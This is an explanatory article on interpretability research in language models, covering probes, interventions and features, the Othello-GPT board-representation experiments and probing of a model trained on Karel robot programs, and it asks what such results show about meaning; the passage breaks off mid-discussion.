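# Internal representation and meaning in large language models: what interpretability results can show

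## What is the difference between an internal representation and its meaning?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how the text continues. As it processes a text, the network computes long lists of numbers, which interpretability researchers study to find out how the model arrives at its output. From some of these lists, they can determine the position on a game board, whether a subject is singular or plural, or whether a sentence is true. They usually say that the model "represents" this information.

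A report that a model represents X can claim more than the finding supports. A researcher can measure whether a list of numbers inside the model varies with X, but it is harder to establish whether the list means X, in the way that a road sign means that a bend is coming. Philosophers were debating what would make such a claim true of a brain state long before language models existed.

### Tokens, layers and internal states

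Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the training task as next-token prediction, in which the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, given all the tokens before it. After "To be or not to", a trained model might give "be" the highest probability. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that set how strongly one part affects another) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers don't explicitly teach the network what a noun or a cat is in this phase. They then turn the model into a chatbot by training it further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers.

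At each token position, the network keeps a single vector, a list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Attention brings in information from other positions. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, the vector at the first layer encodes little more than which token is at that position. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores are the prediction. An internal state is the vector at one layer and one position, and the interesting states are those between the first and last layers.

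### Probes, interventions and features

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a chosen property from a model's internal states. The most common kind is the linear probe, whose predicted probabilities are softmax(Wh + b), where h is the internal state and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The researcher fits only W and b and leaves the language model unchanged. If the probe does well on texts it wasn't trained on, the state carries information about the property, except that a probe for nouns, for example, can succeed by memorising which words are nouns. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, therefore train a second probe on labels assigned to words at random and subtract its score from the real probe's score, so that only the difference counts as evidence about the property.

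In an intervention, a researcher edits a model's internal state to see whether the output changes as predicted. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a sentence with the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". When they suppressed the components they had labelled "Texas" and activated "California" components collected from a similar prompt about Oakland, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

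Components of this sort go by the name of features. A feature is a direction in the space of internal states, or some other component, that researchers treat as one unit and give a label. Single neurons make poor units because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each internal state as a sum

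h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

in which n is large but only a few of the activities a are above zero for any given text. Each d is the direction of one feature. Lindsey and colleagues used a relative of this method, with 30 million features.

A person or another language model labels a feature after it has been found, by reading the passages on which it is most active and writing a short description. Lindsey and colleagues call their own labels very rough interpretations. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the experimenter sets the number of directions in advance, a language model then assigns a phrase to each, and the procedure does not guarantee that the resulting dictionary captures a basic level of meaning.

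### A state that is active for cats

Suppose that researchers find a feature in the middle layers of some model that is active when a text concerns cats. Veterinary notes activate it, and so do advice on litter trays and a short story with a kitten in it. They label it "cats". (The example is invented, but the procedure is the usual one.) The label is one of at least four candidates for what the state is about:

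- cats, the animals
- the word "cat"
- talk about cats
- contexts in which the word "purr" is likely to follow

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the thing inside the system, from its content, which is what that thing is about. Here the vehicle is a direction in a space of vectors. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both, sometimes meaning the direction and sometimes what it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. This double usage hides the fact that finding the direction and establishing its content are separate discoveries. Researchers can locate the cat state exactly without ruling out any of the four candidates for its content.

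### Four claims in one sentence

"Representation" has a similar double life. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, note that engineers use it for any internal encoding that helps a model learn or generalise, and they have no quarrel with that. Philosophers ask for more than an encoding that tracks something. So the sentence "the model represents cats" can make any of these claims:

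1. **Decodable:** someone could tell from the state whether the text concerns cats.
2. **Used:** the model's later computation depends on the state.
3. **About something:** the state has a content, so it can be wrong.
4. **About cats in particular:** its content is cats and none of the rivals.

Each can hold while the next fails.

A probe might separate cat texts from other texts perfectly, yet deleting the cat direction might change none of the model's predictions, because the model uses other information to get from "cat" to "purr". *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) reports a similar result in very small models trained on strings of nested brackets. The depth of nesting was decodable, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth on the harder versions of the task, but deleting the depth directions did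 not reduce the models' accuracy. Blocking attention to the matching bracket, by contrast, reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random connection reduced it by 0.014. The depth directions may still have had some use, since other edits suggested that they help to steer attention. When a researcher has shown only that a property can be decoded, "decodable information" is a safer term than "representation", which should be kept for cases where there is evidence that the model uses the information.

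The fact that a network uses a state does not give that state meaning either. When rain fills a gutter and makes it sag, the sag carries information about the rainfall and also sends the water to one end. Yet nobody calls the sag mistaken when a neighbour's hose has caused it. Suppose the cat state becomes active on a passage about foxes and raises the probability of "purr". That might be an error about foxes, or it might equally be what this kind of input causes in this network, with no more error than in the gutter. Millière and Buckner likewise hold that decodability and causal influence together do not distinguish a representation, which can misrepresent, from a mere link in a causal chain. Most philosophers try to explain the difference in terms of the state's function.

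Suppose the cat state does have such a function and can be wrong, and it becomes active in the middle of a tax statute. There are no cats in the statute, the word "cat" does not occur, nobody is talking about cats, and "purr" is not about to follow. The state is wrong on every reading, so the fact that it can be wrong doesn't help us decide which reading is correct. Landau and Keren trace this difficulty to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who called it the disjunction problem.

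### Why ordinary text does not separate the candidates

For some inputs, whether a state should be active depends on which of the four candidate contents it has. In the table, "yes" means that a state with the content in the column heading should be active.

| Input | Cats | The word "cat" | Talk about cats | "purr" likely next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The cat settled on her lap and began to" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
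| "El gato duerme en la" | yes | no | yes | no |
| "The noun 'cat' has three" | no | yes | no | no |
| "With new spark plugs in, the engine began to" | no | no | no | yes |
| A photograph of a cat, without text | yes | no | no | no |

Most English writing about cats resembles the top row. It uses the word "cat", is about cats, and makes words like "purr" more likely than they would be elsewhere. A researcher who reads the twenty passages on which the state is most active will probably find that all twenty are like this and fit all four labels. Interventions on the same texts have the same problem, because deleting the state should make "purr" less likely whichever label is right. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports a related complication, which it credits to Harding: one vehicle can carry several contents, so when an edit damages a model's performance, the damage may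 not show which content was responsible.

The remedy is to build the unusual inputs on purpose, which works fairly well for the word "cat". If the state is active for "gato" and inactive for remarks about "cat" as a three-letter noun, it probably doesn't represent the word itself. Work on real models suggests that many states would pass such a test. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) examined how five models handle named entities, where one entity can have several names and several entities can share a name. Internal states grouped mentions of the same entity and kept different entities apart, with scores between 0.66 and 0.9 on measures similar to precision and recall. A score of 0.66 still reflects many errors, but a state that tracked only spelling could not distinguish two entities with the same name at all. *Before the Word* (2026)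 cites experiments by Dumas and colleagues, who moved internal states between translation prompts and argued from the results that a concept can be separated from the language of the output.

The "purr" candidate is harder to dismiss, partly because the answer depends on whether a researcher examines what activates the state or what the state makes the model produce. Labels usually come from the texts that activate a feature. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compares these with labels based on the feature's effect on the model's output, and finds that the two kinds of description sometimes combine into a meaning that neither gives alone. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) defines an input score, which takes the tokens on which a feature is most active and measures what share of them are also among the tokens it most favours when its direction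 is converted directly into vocabulary scores. A cat state that responds to "cat" and "kitten" and favours those same tokens scores high. If it responds to "cat" but favours "purr" and "meow", it scores low, and the label "cats" seems to describe only part of its meaning.

Real models seem to contain states of both sorts. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues found "Texas" features and, later in the computation, separate "say Austin" features. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* labels each state with the words it makes a model more likely to produce, averaged over a thousand prompts. Many of these words are neither in the input nor the next word of the output. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the method returned "halfway" and "done". Neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer, so such states do more than predict the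 next token. But because the method can only label states with vocabulary items, it will give the same label, "cat", to a state that represents the animal and a state that represents the word.

The sentences in the table can't be used to tell whether the state is about cats or about talk of cats, because a text-only model encounters cats only through text. A photograph might help with a model that accepts images, though a stubborn critic could still say that the state is about talk and pictures.

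### The model's words, and understanding

The meaning of a model's output is distinct from the content of its internal states. The word "cat" in a printed dictionary means cats, even though a dictionary has no internal states. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that a model's words could refer to things through the chain of human uses that runs from the training text back to whoever first named them. Others, such as Bender and Koller, deny that a system trained on text alone can produce meaningful words. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, the model's word "cat" refers to cats even if its internal state for "cat" is about contexts where "purr" appears. Conversely, a model whose only outputs were "yes" and "no" could have a state about cats and no word for them.

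Understanding involves more than a representation and its meaning. Someone who understands what cats are can draw conclusions about them and notice when a story about one makes no sense, even in unfamiliar settings. A single state with the content "cats" would not amount to that. Researchers also use "understanding" in quite different senses, and Millière and Buckner warn that people who leave the term undefined end up talking past one another.

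### Two senses of "emergence"

Machine-learning researchers often use "emergence" for abilities that appear abruptly as models grow. A state can also emerge in the sense that it forms even though the training task does not specify it, whether or not it forms abruptly. The cat state would be an example. Texts about cats continue differently from texts about tax, so a network that distinguishes them predicts better, and training favours weights that make the distinction. Millière and Buckner caution that researchers can often trace a surprising capability back to the training data, as with a model that plays plausible chess after training on thousands of game transcripts.

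Researchers can watch this kind of emergence happen. Wang and colleagues took 19 snapshots of each of two small models during training and tracked 12 concepts, such as part of speech and broad classes of noun. At each snapshot they asked how far the prediction error depended on the directions a probe uses. If g is the gradient of the error with respect to the internal state, and U spans the probe's k directions out of d, then the share of the gradient that falls within those directions is

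π = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖²

A random set of k directions would capture k/d on average, so the measure is log₂(π ÷ (k/d)) minus the same quantity for the probe trained on random labels. This measure first peaked before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 of the 12 in the larger one. Training pressure on a concept's directions therefore generally appeared before the concept became much easier to decode.

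The same measurements on the cat state would show quite precisely when it formed, and the date would be the same whether the state was about cats or about contexts where "purr" is likely to come next. A state can also be said to emerge when it comes to be about something, and dating that from training snapshots requires a theory of what gives a state its content. Many of the philosophers in this debate hold that content depends on what training selected the state for. If so, the "purr" reading has an advantage initially, because the first phase of training selects only for predicting the next word.

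## What did the Othello experiments show about representations that form in training?

Othello is a board game with short rules, and the list of moves determines the exact position. This makes it a good test of whether a network forms internal states that its training task doesn't specify, because researchers can check those states against the correct board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves alone and then looked for the board inside it. They wanted to know whether a network that predicts moves well has only learned correlations between moves or tracks the position that makes the moves legal.

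### Learning legal moves from transcripts

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, and a disc can change colour many times after it is placed. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) stresses that whether a move is legal depends on the discs across the whole board, not on any simple local feature of the previous move.

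Li and colleagues treated each game as a sentence and each move as a word, and trained a network to predict the next word. The vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The network had eight layers, and each internal state was a list of 512 numbers. The researchers didn't give it the rules, a board, or any indication that B4 is next to C4. They trained one version on human championship games, from a collection of about 140,000, and another on 20 million synthetic games in which a program chose legal moves at random.

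They then checked how often the network's most probable next move was illegal in games it hadn't been trained on. The error rate was 0.01% after training on synthetic games and 5.17% after training on championship games, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To test for memorisation, they removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. A network trained on the rest made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time. Some positions in the excluded games can also arise from other openings, but the network's input contains only moves, so it can't have been recalling the excluded move sequences.

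### Reading the board from internal states

Li and colleagues trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to predict from an internal state of the network whether the square was empty, black or white. Linear probes did badly. Their best error rate on the network trained on synthetic games was 20.4%, not much lower than the roughly 27% they had on an untrained network.

The researchers then tried a probe with one hidden layer, softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂h)), where h is the internal state and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The error rate fell to 1.7% at the seventh layer of the trained network but stayed at about 26% on the untrained network.

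A probe of this kind is itself a small network, so the probe may have computed the board rather than the model, a concern raised in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The same concern applies to probes on models trained on programs. The Othello comparison with an untrained network partly addresses it. The untrained network's states also preserve some information about the moves, but the probe couldn't recover the board from them. Training had therefore supplied something, but it might have been simpler information from which the probe computed the board.

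### Editing the board

To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues edited it. They gave the network a partial game, chose one square, and chose a new state for it, such as black instead of white. At the last position in the transcript they then adjusted the internal state h step by step,

h′ = h − α ∂L/∂h

where L measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board and α sets the size of each step. The probe's own weights stayed fixed. They repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth to the last, because later layers would otherwise bring back information about the original board.

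If N moves are legal on the edited board, the network's N most probable moves should be exactly those. The researchers counted every illegal move in this list and every legal move missing from it. Over 1,000 test cases, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if the network's predictions had not changed. Each illegal move in the list takes the place of a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means an average of 0.12 is about six wrong moves per hundred cases.

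Another 1,000 cases used boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce. On these, the network averaged 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it. No training game can have contained these positions, so the network can't have memorized which moves are legal in them.

### "Mine or yours"

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network with different labels. They labelled each square as empty, holding a disc of the player whose turn it was ("mine"), or holding a disc of the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels. With "black" and "white" labels, a linear probe reached only 75%, and a nonlinear one 98.7%.

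Two moves show the difference. Suppose Black opens at C5, which flips the white disc on D5, and White replies at C4, which flips the black disc on D4.

| Position | Player to move | D5 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After Black plays C5 | White | black, so "yours" | black, so "yours" |
| After White plays C4 | Black | black, so "mine" | white, so "yours" |

D5 keeps its colour but changes from "yours" to "mine", while D4 changes colour but stays "yours". A direction that tracks whether a disc belongs to the player to move will therefore look erratic to anyone checking it against colour.

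The arithmetic also explains why a nonlinear probe succeeded. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. If +1 stands for black and −1 for white, the colour of the disc is

c = m × t

A linear probe can only compute weighted sums, and no weighted sum of m and t separates the black cases (+1, +1 and −1, −1) from the white ones (+1, −1 and −1, +1). A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product of m and t. So Li and colleagues' probe was probably doing some of the computation, as the sceptic suspected, although the ownership of each square was already there for it to use. The 75% figure is consistent with this explanation. About half the squares hold a disc on average over a game, so a probe that could detect empty squares but did no better than chance on colours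 would get about a quarter of the board wrong.

Turns don't always alternate, because a player without a legal move has to pass. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin's student report on a retrained version of the network, therefore labelled squares by who was actually to move. Baldwin also trained a probe for the turn itself, and it was more than 99% accurate. In one example, switching the turn from White to Black after the first layer made the network give high probability to nearly all of Black's legal moves, plus two illegal ones. The later layers had rebuilt the board to match the new turn, with a few squares wrong. The network appears to have both m and t, and to use t to compute m.

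The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction for a square to the internal state at every layer, with no step-by-step optimisation. This produced an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit. When they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, the average was 0.02, compared with 2.73 without an edit.

### Whose categories?

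Li and colleagues concluded from their probes that the board representation appeared to be nonlinear in an essential way. That was a fair reading of the results, but it was true only of the board as described in black and white. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. People who watch a game see black and white discs, but a network that has to predict legal moves for both players has no special need for colour. As *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) observes, whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's.

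A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a representation, since the researcher may have probed for the wrong property. A successful probe can also mislead. Baldwin generated games in which each player favoured one corner of the board, and trained probes to identify that corner. The probes were 99% accurate on a network trained on those games, but they were also 93% accurate on the network trained on unbiased games, which had no corner preferences to learn. The preference correlates with where the discs are, so a probe can usually predict it from the network's representation of the board.

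The relabelling also lets us distinguish between two things the same state could represent, which we couldn't do with ordinary texts about cats in the earlier example. Each change of turn swaps "mine" and "yours" but leaves most discs the same colour, so ordinary games include many cases where the two descriptions differ. The state for D5 is better described as "this disc belongs to the player to move" than as "this disc is black".

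Other choices of label may not have such an answer. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron in a network that has learned physics, whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron could be called a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and the second description might be more natural because Newton's law of gravitation uses the square. They suggest that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer.

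### Larger models

Othello-GPT is much smaller than commercial language models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven models on Othello transcripts, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with about seven billion parameters. After training on the full set of synthetic games, all seven predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Pretraining on ordinary language didn't reliably help. For example, GPT-2's error rate on championship games was 13.6% with pretraining and 5.6% without it.

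Yuan and Søgaard compared models with each other instead of training board probes or editing boards. They took the final-layer states of two models on the same games, looked for a linear mapping from one set to the other, and measured how similar the mapped states were. Similarity scores for seven pairs of models ranged from 69.2% to 97.2%. Yuan and Søgaard regard this as stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes had provided.

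Inferring from two models' similarity that they both have a board seems too strong, because both could encode the recent moves, or how far the game has gone, without either having a board. The comparison also used models trained on only 20,000 games, and on synthetic games those models predicted illegal moves between 27% and 38% of the time. The study does show that much larger models can learn the task, but similarity scores can't show whether they do it with an editable board, as Othello-GPT does.

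### How faithful and complete is the board?

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. If the network worked only this way, the correct board would always appear in the same layer as the correct moves or an earlier one.

Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the network increasingly often had the legal moves right at a layer where the board was still wrong. The result held when they required only 90% of the squares to be correct, and when they looked only at the squares that made the moves legal. The accuracy of the board probes also fell towards the end of the game. Most of the few empty squares left by then are legal moves, so the network may use a shortcut, such as checking whether an empty square has opposing discs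 around it. The represented board still mattered, since edits to positions after move 30 produced only 0.112 errors, against 1.988 without an edit. Nanda and colleagues propose that the network uses several mechanisms at once.

The training data also matters. The lowest error rate Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes reached was 9.4% on the network trained on championship games, compared with 1.7% on the one trained on random legal play. The championship set was far smaller, which may account for much of the gap. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a network trained on better play will represent the board more accurately.

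Baldwin found that the squares could not always be edited independently. In one test, an edit that turned A1 from white to black also turned B2 black, and the network then gave too little probability to B4, a legal move. Its predictions were wrong for the board Baldwin intended but right for the board the probe now read from the network's states. Either the network doesn't represent the two squares entirely separately, or the probe had picked up a correlation between them, and Baldwin couldn't tell which.

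Baldwin tried a more drastic edit, replacing the network's entire internal state at the current position with one calculated from the board of a different game. This discarded whatever else the state contained. In the example shown, the network still clearly separated legal from illegal moves on the substituted board, though not perfectly. Across about 28,000 tests, the substitution worked best at layers 4 and 5, although the board could be read most accurately at layer 6.

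### Three arguments from the board

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use Othello-GPT to argue that a language model can track a changing state of the world. They retell Li's analogy of a crow that sits outside a window and hears two friends call out their Othello moves. After many games, the crow begins to call out legal moves itself. Someone then finds two kinds of seed on its perch, laid out to match the current board. When that person moves some of the seeds, the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement, which makes it hard to maintain that the crow is merely repeating sounds.

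Beckmann and Queloz take seriously the objection that the Othello board may be in the network only in the sense that jet streams are in a climate model. An informed observer could recover jet streams from the model's variables, but nobody would say that the model understands them. Beckmann and Queloz give three replies.

The argument from linearity is that a deep network could have encoded the board in a hopelessly complicated way, but Othello-GPT stores it in a format that a linear probe can read and that matches the game as a player sees it. This is evidence that the probe isn't computing the board state itself. It is a weak reply to the climate example, though, because a weighted sum of wind speeds at the right height and latitude would also indicate a strong jet stream. A property can therefore be linearly readable without the system representing it in any richer sense.

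The argument from isomorphism is about how the directions are arranged. When Beckmann and Queloz projected the probe directions for the 64 squares onto two dimensions, neighbouring squares appeared next to each other and the rows and columns of the board were visible. A network could compute legal moves even if these directions were arranged at random. But Li and colleagues had found a jumbled version of the same grid with probes on an untrained network, so the method may produce part of the pattern. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge this, and say they did not test whether the network uses the arrangement.

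The strongest argument that the model represents the board is the one from causal efficacy. Beckmann and Queloz adopt a standard from recent philosophical work, which says that a state represents something only if it plays a causal role in the relevant behaviour and the system uses it in a way that explains the system's success. The editing experiments show that changing the model's internal board state systematically changes its predicted moves in the way the rules require.

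The edit is unlikely to work merely by pushing the network towards certain moves. Whether a change at D5 makes a given move legal depends on the discs around D5, so the same "mine" direction has to favour different moves in different games. A fixed push towards particular moves couldn't do that a thousand times with hardly any errors. Li and colleagues also measured how much each square's state contributed to the network's top prediction. In the network trained on synthetic games, the squares that mattered were almost always exactly those that made the move legal.

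The argument still has limits. Nanda and colleagues found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. An edit also shows only that the network can act on a changed board. Without edits, the network may compute its predictions another way, as it seems to do in the endgame. Beckmann and Queloz accept that a network may switch between a model of the world and a shortcut. They call Othello-GPT a "fruit fly" experiment because it has a closed board and complete information, and the choice of such a simple setting affects how far the result generalizes.

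### A used board state, or a state about Othello?

Together, the probes and edits justify calling the board state a representation and not merely decodable information. For the small networks, that conclusion is about as secure as any in interpretability research. Saying that the state is about Othello is a further claim.

One difficulty is that the state isn't specific to Othello. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on mixtures of Othello and altered versions of it. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour, and a move is legal if it is next to one of the player's own discs. Probes trained on standard Othello could be used to edit the networks' board state in this variant almost as well as probes trained on the variant itself. The shared state for the square C3 seems to concern who has a disc there, whichever rules apply. That still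 counts as content, since a chess player's idea of a square also survives a change of rules, but it is about a board rather than Othello in particular.

Another of their tests kept the rules but scrambled the names of the squares, so that a different token stood for each move. In a mixed network, the directions for the two versions had an average similarity of 0.03, no better than chance. After a single rotation at each layer, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions given the same treatment. The researchers also fitted one rotation of the internal states using matched games. When they fed standard games into the network and applied this rotation at any single layer except the last, the network predicted the corresponding moves in the scrambled version almost perfectly. The network had therefore learned a structure that doesn't depend on the names of the moves,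 so the structure doesn't determine which square on a real board any part of it stands for.

The synthetic games also raise the question of what the state could be about, because nobody played them. A program worked out each position in order to choose a legal move, and the network received only the resulting list of moves. A defender of the view that the state is about Othello can say that a position is an abstract thing, like a number, and doesn't need a physical board. A critic can say that the state is about the transcript and records which continuations the moves so far allow. No game can distinguish these readings, because two transcripts that lead to the same board with the same player to move allow exactly the same continuations.

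The board reading better explains why the network's state divides into 64 parts, one for each square, that a researcher can change more or less one at a time, with the effects that a disc on that square would have. A state that only recorded permitted continuations would have no particular reason to divide this way. The edits therefore show that the network's computation is organised like a board, but they can't show that it is organised that way because there is a board for it to be about. They would have come out the same if the 60 tokens had been the names of cities and no one had ever made an Othello set.

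## Did a model trained on programs acquire what the programs mean?

The rules of a programming language fix exactly what every program does, so researchers can at least define the meaning they are looking for in a model. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2024), Jin and Rinard trained a small language model on programs that steer a simulated robot, then searched its internal states for the robot's situation at each step. The training data also included the robot's surroundings before and after each program ran, but not in between, whereas Othello-GPT was trained only on lists of moves. Jin and Rinard concluded that the model had learned to represent what the programs do. The first version of their study, *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023), drew the stronger conclusion that language models can learn meaning.

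### What a Karel program means

The programs are written in Karel, a teaching language, and control a robot on an 8-by-8 grid with obstacles and markers. Jin and Rinard left out loops and conditions, so each program is a list of operations drawn from a set of five. `move` takes the robot one square forward unless an obstacle is in the way, `turnRight` and `turnLeft` turn it 90 degrees, and `putMarker` and `pickMarker` add or remove a marker on the robot's square.

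The formal semantics of a language is the set of rules for what its programs do. In Karel, each operation turns one grid into the next:

stateᵢ = exec(operationᵢ, stateᵢ₋₁)

In this sense, the meaning of `turnRight` is a function that takes any grid and returns the same grid with the robot turned clockwise. A program's meaning comes from applying the functions of its operations in order, and the grids it passes through make up its trace. Programs with different texts can have the same effect. For example, `turnLeft, turnRight` leaves the grid unchanged, as an empty program would.

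Jin and Rinard probed for the robot's position, its direction, and whether it was facing an obstacle, rather than for the whole grid. Computer scientists often simplify a program's state this way, and call it abstract interpretation. For instance, the sign of a product depends only on the signs of its factors, so you can track signs without knowing the numbers. You can likewise track the robot's direction without knowing its position, because each operation changes direction the same way wherever the robot is. Position is harder to track because the effect of `move` depends on the direction and on any obstacles.

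### From babble to working programs

The model had 350 million parameters and was trained from scratch on about a million randomly generated programs, each 6 to 10 operations long. In the training text, each program followed several pairs of input and output grids, written row by row with one token per square. The model's only task was to predict the next token.

To test the model, Jin and Rinard gave it new pairs of input and output grids and had it write a program. They counted the program as correct if it turned every input into the matching output, even if it differed from the program that had produced the pairs. By the end of training, 92.4% of the model's programs were correct.

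MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve* describes three phases of training. At first the model's output was repetitive and mostly unusable. It then learned the syntax and wrote programs that looked right but didn't work. In the last phase, more and more of its programs worked. They also became shorter on average than the training programs, which suggests that the model wasn't simply imitating what it had trained on. Jin and Rinard note that part of the shortening comes from always choosing the most probable next token.

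As the model wrote its programs, the researchers recorded its internal states, averaged over all layers, together with the robot's true state. They trained three kinds of probe on these records: a linear probe, one with a single hidden layer, and one with two. At the end of training, the largest probe predicted the robot's current state correctly 82.3% of the time. "Current" here means the state after the operation the model is about to write, so the probe also depends on information about what the model will write next.

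Memorizing the training text can't fully explain this result. The shortest training program had six operations, so the model had never seen the outcome of a program with five or fewer. For states reached after one to five operations, the largest probe got the direction right 86.8% to 89.1% of the time, compared with 87.6% after six.

The first version of the study also relied on a correlation. During training, the accuracy of a linear probe for direction rose almost exactly in step with the share of correct programs (R² = 0.968). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two things that improve during training will tend to correlate.

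### Does the probe run the program?

Jin and Rinard consider a rival explanation, that the model records only the text. Its internal states might contain the input grids and the operations so far, say `turnRight, move`, but not where the robot has ended up. A probe could still get the right answer, because its training labels come from running the programs correctly. It could learn Karel's rules from those labels and apply them to the recorded text, so its accuracy would not show that the model had learned the rules.

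The usual check on a probe, which Wang and colleagues also used, is to train a second probe on random labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced this check. The second probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two probes' scores selectivity. In one comparison, a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.1% for parts of speech on a baseline with random representations and 97.0% on a trained model's second layer. Selectivity was 10.8 points higher on the trained model, which suggests that the baseline's score depended much more on recognising individual words.

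Random labels test whether a probe is memorising, but the worry about Karel is that the probe is calculating the robot's state itself. The state after `turnRight, move` follows by rule from the state after `turnRight`. If Jin and Rinard gave every state a random label, no rule would connect one label to the next, so a probe that had learned to run programs would fail completely on the random labels but still do well on the real ones. Selectivity would therefore be high even if the model stored only a record of the text.

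### Flipping left and right

A better control needs rules that are different but just as easy to follow. In Jin and Rinard's flip semantics, `turnRight` turns the robot left and `turnLeft` turns it right. They left the model and its internal states unchanged, worked out where the robot would have gone under the flipped rules, and trained a new probe to predict that. They also tried an "adversarial" semantics that changes all five operations. In this version, `turnRight` moves the robot forward, `move` turns it left, and `turnLeft` and the two marker operations also become turns.

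Suppose the robot starts facing north with no obstacles nearby, and the program is `turnRight, move`.

| Rules | After `turnRight` | After `move` |
|---|---|---|
| Original | same square, facing east | one square east, facing east |
| Flip | same square, facing west | one square west, facing west |
| Adversarial | one square north, facing north | one square north, facing west |

If the internal states hold only the record `turnRight, move`, a probe should learn the flipped rules as easily as the original ones, and the two scores should match. If the states already encode "one square east, facing east", the probe for the flipped rules must also convert that into "one square west, facing west", so its score should be lower.

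The scores for the current state at the end of training were as follows.

| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The probes score higher on the original rules in every row. But the largest probe scored 80.6% on rules the model had never encountered, so its 82.3% on the original rules is very little evidence by itself. Any case against the rival explanation has to depend on the gaps between the scores, which are 5.9, 2.4 and 1.7 points for the flip semantics.

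### What can such small gaps support?

A small gap doesn't mean that the model stores little about the robot. The flipped state is usually a mirror image of the real one, so a capable probe can convert one into the other. Number the directions clockwise, with north as 0, east as 1, south as 2 and west as 3. If the robot started out facing s and now faces d, then under the flipped rules it would face

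d′ = 2s − d (mod 4)

In the example above, s is 0 and d is 1, so d′ is −1, which is the same as 3, or west. A robot that started facing east and still faces east gets 2 − 1 = 1, so it faces east under both sets of rules. The input grids show the starting direction, so the probe may well have access to all the information required for the conversion. A linear probe can't calculate d′ from s and d alone, for the same reason it couldn't get the colour of an Othello disc from its owner and the player to move. This is consistent with the linear probe having the largest flip gap.

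A flip gap of zero for direction wouldn't prove that the model stores only the text, because the model could store something between a full record and a full state. It might keep the starting direction, s, and, separately, the total number of right turns so far, r, with left turns counted as negative. The robot's real direction is then s + r and its flipped direction is s − r. These are equally easy to work out, so the gap would be zero even though the model had partly run the program by adding up the turns.

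A positive gap, however, counts against the rival explanation only if nothing else makes the original rules easier. *Latent Causal Probing*, a follow-up by Jin and Rinard (2024), identifies two things that might make them easier.

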